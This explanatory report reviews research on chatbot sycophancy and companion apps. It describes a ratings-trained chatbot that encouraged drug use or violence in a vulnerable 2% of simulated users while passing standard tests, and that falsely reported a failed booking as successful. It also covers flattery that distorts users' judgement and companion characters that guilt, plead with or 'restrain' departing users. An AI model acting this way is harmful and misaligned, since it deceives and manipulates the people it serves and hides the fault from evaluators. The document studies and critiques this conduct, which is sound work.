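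### When a few users reward harmful answers

Average results can also hide what happens to a vulnerable minority. Testing this on real people would be unethical, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had one language model play the users and trained another, a small Llama model, on the users' ratings.

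In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was doing what they rewarded. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

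The researchers then set up the training so that only 2% of the therapy users responded well to harmful encouragement. The trained chatbot encouraged those users and gave the others normal advice. It relied on hints in the users' descriptions that the vulnerable ones were gullible or overdependent, but it also learned to target them when the researchers removed these hints. The chatbot scored about the same on standard sycophancy tests as it had before this training.

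The simulated users were crude. No company would knowingly reward advice to take drugs, but one that trains on thumbs-up ratings doesn't choose what each user rewards. If a few users reliably reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot can learn to give it to them while the company's average scores stay the same.

### Does warmth make a chatbot less accurate?

Companion app developers want warm characters, but training a model to be warm may cause errors even if the training uses no ratings. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took answers from real conversations and had them rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers, then tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common myths and conspiracy theories.

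The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the paper's summary gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user felt down and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the user, while the warm model sympathised and agreed.

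Fine-tuning can damage a model in other ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Depending on the test, these models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on knowledge. This suggests that they had mostly kept their abilities, even though they answered less accurately in conversation.

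The researchers had expected this because people often soften the truth to protect a relationship, and language models learn from what people write. A model that learns to sound like a caring friend may therefore also learn to tell white lies. When Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to make a model seek a relationship, the model also became more sycophantic. But neither experiment proves that making a model warmer must make it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues rewarded only the imitation of a warm style, whereas a company could train for both warmth and accuracy.

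### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

Measured sycophancy depends on the test. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) asked 102 models from 17 companies for advice on decisions where the user already leaned one way. Every model gave more points in favour of the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance showed no trend over time, even though Kirk and colleagues found that models had been growing warmer.

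Other tests find large differences between models. The *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts with the opinion implied in the user's message. Among leading models, it ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.2% to 47.9% across 14 models. These results don't necessarily contradict the first test, because a model can give the same factual answers regardless of the user's opinion and still list more reasons for the choice the user seems to want.

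Averages may also understate the problem for companion AI, because most test questions have fairly clear answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared such questions with ones that a model answered inconsistently when asked repeatedly. A user's fairly confident opinion shifted the answers by about 40 percentage points more in these uncertain cases. A question such as whether to forgive a friend is more like the uncertain cases than the clear ones.

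Personal information about the user adds to the sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 points on average. It rose in all 14 models, and the increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Maya's app does something similar whenever it puts notes about the user in front of a new message. The profiles in this experiment were synthetic, so the effect in a real app could be larger or smaller.

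### Which remedies have worked?

The near-zero scores of some recent models show that developers can largely remove at least some forms of sycophancy. The scores don't show which part of the training was responsible, but researchers have tested several possible remedies in experiments.

One way to reduce flattery is to change what the reward model favours. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model was scoring, and the reward model then consistently picked less sycophantic answers. This required no new ratings from people, but the reward model still performed much worse than an ideal one that always preferred the truth.

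Apps can also limit how much information about the user they give the model. The effect of a profile fell from 7.0 to 3.9 points when Bhattacharjee and colleagues put thousands of words of mathematical conversation between the profile and the message. A more practical option for an app is to leave the profile out when a user needs a factual correction. This is harder for companion apps because remembering the user is part of the product.

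Yang and colleagues recommend selecting better data from pre-training onwards, because much of the sycophancy appears early. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing the preference data so that it doesn't reward agreement when the user needs correcting. This is sensible, but they have not yet trained a model on rebalanced data to see how much it helps.

Remedies can also hide the problem. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, in some runs as much as three quarters of the total. The therapy chatbot remained nearly as harmful but did better on standard safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and it stopped the booking chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to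 visit New York in such weather.

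## What does constant agreement do to users' judgement and relationships?

In experiments, people mostly don't notice and discount an AI's flattery as they might a salesman's. Those who receive a flattering answer about a quarrel become surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, and they think the advice was better. The measured effects on friendships over several weeks are much smaller. The evidence for the most serious reported harms, delusions and deaths, is mostly individual cases and lawsuits.

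### How often chatbots take the user's side

Many tests of sycophancy check whether a model will agree with a false statement. Personal advice seldom has a correct answer to check against, so *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) measures how often models approve of what the user did. The paper calls unwarranted approval of this kind "social sycophancy". A model can show it even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

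The researchers collected replies from 11 models to 3,027 requests for personal advice. Each request also had a human answer, either a popular Reddit reply or one by a professional advice columnist. Where the human advisers clearly took a side, they approved of the user's action 39% of the time.

According to the article's summary, AI "affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans". Taken literally, that would put the models at about 58%, but the gap is much larger. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), lists the rates for each model. They run from 77% to 94% and average 87%. The difference is therefore 48 percentage points, and the models approved more than twice as often as people did. (The Science article gives 48 for these requests and 49 overall, without spelling out how it averaged.)

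These rates exclude replies that were neutral or only implied approval, because human labellers could not reliably tell the two apart. This removes 68% of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's. When all replies are counted, nine of the 11 models still gave explicit approval more often than people did, but Qwen and Mistral-7B did not.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against all 2,000 writers, but the models cleared them in 51% of cases. On its own, this doesn't show a bias towards the writer, because each model had to choose between two verdicts and choosing at random would have cleared about half the writers. We would also need to know how often the models blamed people whom readers had cleared.

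Another test used 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models took a side, they approved of the act 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones do far better on tests of factual agreement.

The models' answers could be compared with those of people other than strangers on Reddit. In a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepted the main findings but raised questions about method and interpretation. In their response, Cheng and her colleagues conceded that any single human comparison is imperfect, since people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They chose outsiders with no stake in the dispute because users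 often see AI that way. Companion apps invite comparison with close friends, and nobody yet knows whether the models would look more or less flattering by that standard.

### What one flattering answer does

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and spends the rest of Christmas in tears. Participants read a reply saying either that he had done nothing wrong and had tried to be thoughtful, or that he had been inconsiderate.

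In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed it to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour. The table shows how average ratings after flattering conversations differed from those after critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

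| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smaller when the quarrel was real, presumably because people already had firm opinions about it, but a full point on a seven-point scale is still a lot for one short chat. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one. One likely reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to discuss that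 person's point of view.

The flattering chatbot was realistic. When the researchers gave the same conversations to the ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, both models approved of the users' actions at rates much closer to the flattering chatbot's than to the critical one's.

The critical chatbot was less realistic, which makes the results harder to interpret. No group received a neutral answer, so the gap could come from flattery making people stubborn, from criticism making them contrite, or from both. The researchers also deliberately kept the participants' own quarrels ambiguous, and no one established who had been right. Some participants may have behaved well, in which case the critical chatbot was the one that misled them. The experiments do establish that people's view of their own conduct shifts towards whatever the chatbot has been told to say about it.

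### A machine-like tone and an AI label

Making a chatbot sound less like a friend may not weaken the effect of its flattery. In the experiment on style, half of the replies were chatty and affectionate, and half were neutral in tone. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make peace. The estimate for feeling in the right is fairly precise. A friendly style changed the two-point effect of flattery by −0.07 points, with a confidence interval from −0.51 to 0.38. This result suggests that if Maya dropped the endearments but still agreed that the exam was unfair, her user would be about as convinced.

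Labelling replies as AI-written didn't reduce the effect of flattery either. The researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI rated its quality 0.64 points lower and trusted its integrity about one point less. But the flattery's effect on participants' judgement of the dispute did not differ significantly between the groups. A notice that a character is an AI can therefore lower users' opinion of it without making its flattery less influential.

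Flattery also had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. The ethicist Cody Turner tells Parshall in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that users subconsciously see computers as objective.

The flattery can also be hard to spot because the models seldom told users outright that they were right. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of someone who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. In the live chats, 7% of participants with the flattering chatbot and 8% of those with the critical one described their chatbot as objective or unbiased in their comments.

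After the live chat, participants who had the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Ratings like these are used in training, which is partly why chatbots flatter users.

### What people want from friends and get from flattery

Friends can correct a chatbot's bad advice, provided that people still talk to them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 American adults, of what flattery does to friendships. Two of the researchers, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, also worked on the earlier experiments. The new studies include a neutral chatbot, which the earlier experiments lacked. It offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Because language models tend to flatter, the researchers ran each of its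 replies through the model a second time to remove any validating phrases.

Researchers first asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem, either with someone close to them or with an AI. People cared much more about emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) when talking to someone close to them than to an AI. There was no clear difference for information and practical advice.

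Another 391 people then discussed a problem with a flattering or a neutral chatbot. The flattering one scored higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), both of which people had said they wanted from those close to them. It also made people feel more certain (d = 0.39), but it was not noticeably more informative.

In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, talked to one of the chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18). They were also more inclined to feel that they had talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). These are small effects on expectations, and nobody checked whether that conversation took place or how it went.

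### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth study is the most informative because it lasted three weeks. It included 1,364 adults, chosen to match the US census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week with it about personal matters. The table compares the flattering chatbot with the neutral one.

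| Outcome | Flattering compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real social contact (1 to 7) | 5.51 against 5.70 (d = 0.20) |
| How much more people felt understood by other people than by the AI | 0.13 points against 0.56 (d = 0.25) |
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | 0.37 points weaker (d = 0.19) |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference (d = −0.03) |
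| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference (d = −0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference (d = 0.01) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No clear difference (d = 0.06) |

Participants came to feel almost as well understood by the flattering chatbot as by the people in their lives. This seems to be because they felt much better understood by the chatbot, since they did not feel clearly less understood by people. They felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

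Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In their statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounts for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. But this analysis can't establish what came first. Someone who has had a bad few weeks with friends may feel less understood by them, and so less satisfied, whatever the chatbot does. The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that the flattering chatbot turns users against the people they complain about. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the chatbot did not lead them to blame the other person more.

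The difference in satisfaction is credible but small, 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers had planned it as an exploratory measure. Because the comparison is with a neutral chatbot, flattery may have made people less satisfied, or neutral conversations may have made them more so. People spent as much time with others as before, and neither chatbot was better for emotional wellbeing, which agrees with the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

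The researchers chose topics where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and this probably made the effects larger than they would be in ordinary use. But the chatbot had no persona or memory, and participants used it only every other day or so, which may have made the effects smaller. The effects were no stronger in people with weak social networks, though one might expect flattery to appeal mainly to the lonely.

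In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so these are first impressions, but they suggest that many users would pick a flattering personality if offered a choice. The other 45.4% chose a chatbot that didn't flatter them, so a company that makes every character agreeable isn't giving everyone what they want.

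### How selected facts can mislead a careful reasoner

Flattery may also compound. A user voices a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user comes back a little surer. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether this loop requires a gullible user. They simulated the opposite, a user who revises beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. (Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in.)

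Suppose that Maya's user wonders whether his friends are avoiding him. In fact they aren't. With this example put into their model, the assumptions are:

- He starts undecided, at 50%.
- Before each reply, Maya has two relevant facts, say that Sam didn't answer a text and that Priya suggested lunch. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
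- Maya mentions one fact. An impartial chatbot picks it at random, and a sycophantic one picks whatever supports the view he has just expressed.
- He voices each view as often as he believes it. If he is 60% sure that his friends are avoiding him, he says so 60% of the time.
- He assumes that Maya is impartial, and he has no other source of information.

He mentions his worry, and Maya brings up the unanswered text. A sign like that has a probability of 0.6 if his friends are avoiding him and 0.4 if they aren't, so his new belief is

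(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60

The next day Maya mentions another such sign, and he updates again:

(0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.69

Each sign multiplies the odds by 1.5. Once the user has heard twelve more signs of avoidance than of friendship, he is over 99% sure of something false, which is the researchers' threshold for a "catastrophic" spiral.

With an impartial chatbot this rarely happens, because in the long run he hears three encouraging facts for every two discouraging ones. A sycophantic Maya can find a true fact to support his worry unless both of the day's facts point the other way, so she has one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) instead of 40%. His arithmetic is correct and her facts are true, but he mistakenly treats the facts she selected as a random sample. If he knew that she always picked a fact to suit him, her first one should raise his confidence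 in the worry only from 50% to 57%.

The loop can strengthen true beliefs as well as false ones. On days when the user says that his friends like him, Maya finds evidence for that instead. In simulations, the same process quickly made some users certain of the truth. Maya isn't trying to delude him, and which belief he ends up with depends partly on luck in the first few exchanges.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 levels of sycophancy. When the chatbot could invent facts and flattered in every reply, half the simulated users ended up in a catastrophic spiral. Spirals were rarer when the chatbot was restricted to true facts, but even if it flattered in only one reply in ten, they were more common than with an impartial chatbot. So a company can't solve the problem just by stopping its chatbot from making things up.

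The researchers also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how much. This made spirals much less common, but they were still somewhat more common than with an impartial chatbot when the sycophantic one flattered in 10% to 50% of its replies. When it flattered more often, the user could detect it. For these warned users, a chatbot that selected true facts was more misleading than one that made up false ones, because the selection was harder to detect.

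Users who have been warned about sycophancy still face some risk, but probability theory keeps it low in percentage terms. If a user starts out 50% sure of a false claim and has a correct picture of how the chatbot might behave, his chance of ever becoming 99% sure of it is at most about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy he considers possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that a small percentage of a billion users is still a great many people. In their simulations, users who take the chatbot to be impartial face a much larger risk.

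These results come from simulated users, so they show that flattery could be enough to produce false certainty, but not how often it does. Real users also hear from Sam and Priya. In the three-week trial, people with the flattering chatbot became no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one, and certainty did not grow over time. The trial was a weak test of a spiral, because the chatbot forgot each conversation and participants didn't have to return to the same belief. A companion that saves notes and a user with one growing worry would be closer to the model's conditions.

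### Reported delusions

Real cases motivated the simulations. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he cut ties with his family and took more ketamine. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect the chatbot was flattering them, but their delusions continued to deepen for a time.

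The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of what people often call "AI psychosis" by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper. The paper also cites press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Despite the name, the reported cases range from a grandiose idea about mathematics to a complete break with reality.

The cases show that some people have developed or deepened delusions during long conversations with chatbots that supported those delusions, but not how many of them would have become ill anyway. Among hundreds of millions of users, many will have a first episode of psychosis each year, and some will talk to a chatbot about it because they talk to it about everything. A person who is becoming ill may also sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend more time online, so heavy use can be an early symptom as well as a cause. Torres' case is harder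 to interpret because ketamine can itself distort a person's sense of reality. If he took more of it because the chatbot told him to, the drug would be part of how the chatbot harmed him, but if his drug use was already affecting him, it would be another possible explanation for his delusions.

A count of known cases could be too low as well as too high. Families may never see the conversations, and people who still believe in their discovery have no reason to report it as a delusion.

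### Lawsuits over deaths and breakdowns

Two of the best-known lawsuits concern teenagers who died by suicide. The plaintiff in Garcia, a 2024 Florida case, blames a Character.AI chatbot, and the plaintiffs in Raine, a 2025 case, blame ChatGPT. Many more people have since sued OpenAI. One mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

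*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints from two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The harms they list include encouraging delusions and failing to discourage suicide. They also present sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependence. Four others came from private individuals or their families in San Francisco. One of these concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which brought the case.

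Everything in a complaint is an allegation. A plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote, and the company has not yet answered. When a judge allows a case to go ahead, the judge has usually decided whether the claims would be sufficient in law if they were true. A settlement normally ends a case without a finding about what caused the death, and companies may settle because a trial would be expensive or embarrassing. Only a judgment after the evidence has been heard settles the facts, and only for the people in that case. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from November 2026, described whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible as still an open question.

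Lawsuits can still uncover evidence that researchers rarely see. Full transcripts show whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, whether the chatbot challenged it, and whether it suggested other help. Internal documents may show what the company knew. For the man with bipolar disorder, such records could establish that ChatGPT supported his delusions, but not how the episode would have gone without it, because bipolar disorder can cause delusions on its own.

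A court can still reach a decision, because the plaintiff in an American civil case generally has to show that the product more likely than not contributed to the harm, and a chatbot can contribute to a death without being the only cause. But even a well-founded verdict about one person wouldn't show how often chatbots cause such harm, or whether they prevent some deaths by persuading other users to seek help.

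To estimate the effect of sycophancy on users, researchers would need to compare similar people who used more and less sycophantic chatbots, but assigning vulnerable people to a flattering chatbot for months would be unethical. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 came close to being an accidental experiment, since it made one product more sycophantic for a great many people at once. Researchers could in principle compare psychiatric emergencies before and after it, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and Torres' delusion took weeks to develop.

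## How do companion apps keep users from leaving?

Apps sold as companions have more direct ways than flattery to keep people talking. They reward users for coming back each day, charge them to see what a character remembers, and send them messages in the character's name when they haven't opened the app. Some characters also object when a user says goodbye. In one experiment, such a reply kept people in the chat about six times as long as a plain farewell, although they didn't enjoy it more.

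### From sign-up to cancellation

Rauh and colleagues started with a list of more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focus on relationships and let people customise a character (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). One researcher then followed a fixed script in each app while recording the screen. The researcher signed up, created a character and tried everything the app offered for free, then bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and cancelled. The script also included breaks of 4 and 25 hours, to see which notifications arrived and how the character greeted the returning user.

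At least two team members reviewed each recording separately, using a list of questions such as whether a screen hid a choice or presented the character as tired or hungry. They counted dark patterns whether or not they seemed intentional. They made 575 annotations, including 276 of dark patterns and 171 of anthropomorphism.

In 61 of those 171 cases, the app presented the character as having inner states such as emotions or desires. In another 46, it presented the character as able to do things in the physical world, such as go out for coffee with the user. Characters also claimed a bond almost immediately, and many expressed longing for the user from the first conversation. This helps the company later, because a character can hardly act hurt when a user leaves unless it has already claimed a relationship.

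Paradot and Replika accounted for 109 of the 171 annotations, but an app with more screens has more to annotate, so the counts are a poor way to rank the apps. The audit also covers only a new user's experience, on an account registered as male and looking for female characters, and it can't show how users react. Among the Google Play reviews the team examined, those that mentioned human-like features were more often positive than negative, and one reviewer called a Nomi character both "cool and creepy". Many users evidently want these features, which is why they work so well at keeping people on the apps.

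### How attachment becomes use and payment

The simplest method is the daily reward, which gives people a reason to open the app even when they have nothing to say. Linky put its reward on the subscription screen, so users who came for free currency also saw the offer to subscribe. The currency also brings users back, because those who have bought some and spent most of it have to return, and perhaps buy more, to use what is left.

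Replika, Linky and Paradot also score the user's relationship with the character. Paradot awards "relationship points" for certain actions, and users who earn enough points move up a level. Higher levels in these apps unlock features such as greater "intimacy" with the character. Friends usually become closer through shared experiences, but these apps offer closeness as a reward for using them in ways the company has chosen. Users also have something to lose by leaving, since someone who has spent three months reaching a high level with one companion would have to start from the bottom with another. Rauh and colleagues argue convincingly that such scoring contradicts the apps' claims to help people practise realistic social interaction.

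Replika's invented diary supplies topics for the next conversation. Annotators said some entries seemed to encourage users to reveal more about themselves. Such disclosures can be profitable, because the more a companion has recorded about a user, the less appealing it is to start again with a new one. Paradot also charges users to see its notes, even though they supplied the information in them. The app displayed a message that the character was forming memories, but when the researcher clicked to see them, an offer to upgrade appeared.

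Some apps contact people who have stopped using them for a while. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. It also lets users write to each other, so it was often unclear whether a message came from a person or a character. Users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn the notifications off, while Linky and Paradot both gave users currency for turning notifications on. A shop's notification is easy to recognise as advertising, but a message from a character who sounds worried about you is harder to ignore, even if the company sent it for the same reason.

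Apps can also use the character to sell things. Replika displayed it in the background of the subscription screen, and it reacted happily when the user bought it something. All five apps disclosed that a feature cost money only after the user had started to use it.

Mobile games use many of these techniques, but companion apps apply them to something the user may love. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a loop in which a chatbot's constant presence makes people rely on it emotionally, which keeps them using it. This loop is plausible for some heavy users, but not inevitable. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warm models less engaging over time.

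Near the end of the audit, the researcher told each character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged the researcher to stay and said it would miss them deeply. Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?", and Replika's asked why they were cancelling. HiWaifu's character made the user feel slightly guilty but then walked away. Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression, which may have been a malfunction. These were single replies, and any of the apps might have answered differently on another day.

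### What happened after 1,200 goodbyes

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp, tested goodbyes on a much larger scale. They had noticed that some people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, between 11% and 20% did so, depending on the dataset, and on some apps more than half did after a long conversation. De Freitas points out that when users say goodbye, the company learns they are about to leave while it can still respond. It gets no warning when they just close the app.

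The team held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. Two people independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they almost always agreed. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate is probably below 2%.

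The manipulative replies used six tactics. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because some replies combined two.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Hurt at being left | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Teasing hook | Offers to show a selfie from that day | 16% |
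| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

The researchers staged these conversations, so the figures don't measure how often real users get such replies. Most people leave without saying goodbye and would never trigger them. But the characters behaved this way after only four exchanges, before much of a relationship could have formed.

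### One reply after a 15-minute chat

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and his colleagues recruited 1,161 American adults to talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot the researchers had built with GPT-4 to resemble a companion. Participants then had to choose and send a farewell message. Jessie replied at random with either a kind goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, worded like those in the audit. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes. They received extra pay for extra time, but didn't know this in advance. The table shows what they did on average after Jessie's reply.

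| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further words | Further time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Teasing hook | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| Hurt at being left | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |

All five tactics increased all three measures. (The Harvard Gazette says all six had an effect, but the experiment didn't include ignoring the goodbye.) The teasing hook, in which Jessie said she had one more thing to say, was easily the most effective, with d = 1.31 for the number of messages. It is also the source of the widely quoted "14-fold" increase. Messages rose from 0.23 to 3.60, an increase of 3.37, which is a little over 14 times the starting figure.

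The multiple is so large partly because people who got a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing. The hook added less than a minute and a half to the conversation, which is trivial for one person on one evening. It could matter more if a user gets such a reply every night, or if the extra minute turns into an hour, but the experiment ended after ten minutes and couldn't test either possibility.

There are two other reasons for caution. Participants said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so they may have been less determined to leave than someone with a real reason to go. Every manipulative reply also gave them something to respond to, which a plain goodbye doesn't. Some people would have answered even a harmless question from Jessie, such as what they were having for dinner. Without testing such a question, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from manipulation and how much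 from having something to reply to.

The hook seems to work even without an existing bond. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, chosen to represent the US population, half talked to the chatbot for 5 minutes and half for 15. The hook increased further chatting by about the same amount in both groups. No experiment has tested whether a tactic like "I need you" becomes more powerful after six months with the same character.

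### Why people stayed

After the first experiment, participants rated how angry, curious or guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing the chat. The researchers then checked which of these feelings could account for the extra engagement. A feeling could do so only if it was stronger after a manipulative reply than after a plain one, and if people who felt it more also kept chatting more.

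Curiosity passed this test for the teasing hook. Anger passed it for all five tactics, but only for the number of messages and words, not for time. This may be because angry people send a quick protest and leave. The averages in the table fit this explanation. People wrote about five words per message after the hook and about ten after Jessie grabbed them by the arm.

Enjoyment didn't explain any of the increase. The second experiment shows this more clearly. After the longer conversation, people who got the hook rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for those who got a plain goodbye, but the two groups' enjoyment ratings were nearly the same (57 and 58). The people who got the hook didn't find the prospect of more conversation unpleasant, but they stayed without expecting to enjoy it any more than the people who left.

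This sort of analysis is weaker than the comparison between replies, because the replies were assigned at random but people's feelings about them were not. People also described their feelings only after chatting, so someone who argued with Jessie for two minutes may have been angry because of the argument.

The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants had sent at least one more message. Three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving. All of those who got the hook showed curiosity, while a third of those whom Jessie restrained reacted negatively, for instance by asking whether she was threatening them. Overall, 43% were simply polite. One participant assured Jessie, "You have been more than enough," after she pleaded that she was afraid of being alone.

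People were most often polite after the two messages with the mildest-looking results in the table, the complaint that they were leaving too soon (55%) and the plea not to leave (54%). Guilt did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and his colleagues think 15 minutes may be too short for anyone to feel guilty about abandoning a chatbot. Participants seem to have followed the ordinary rule against leaving while someone is still talking.

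### What clinging costs the company

Pressuring users to stay a little longer may make them more likely to quit the app altogether. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented companion app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 when the character answered a goodbye neutrally, 74 when it restrained the user and 70 when it pleaded. People who read the restraining or pleading replies were also much more inclined to warn others about the app, and more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued.

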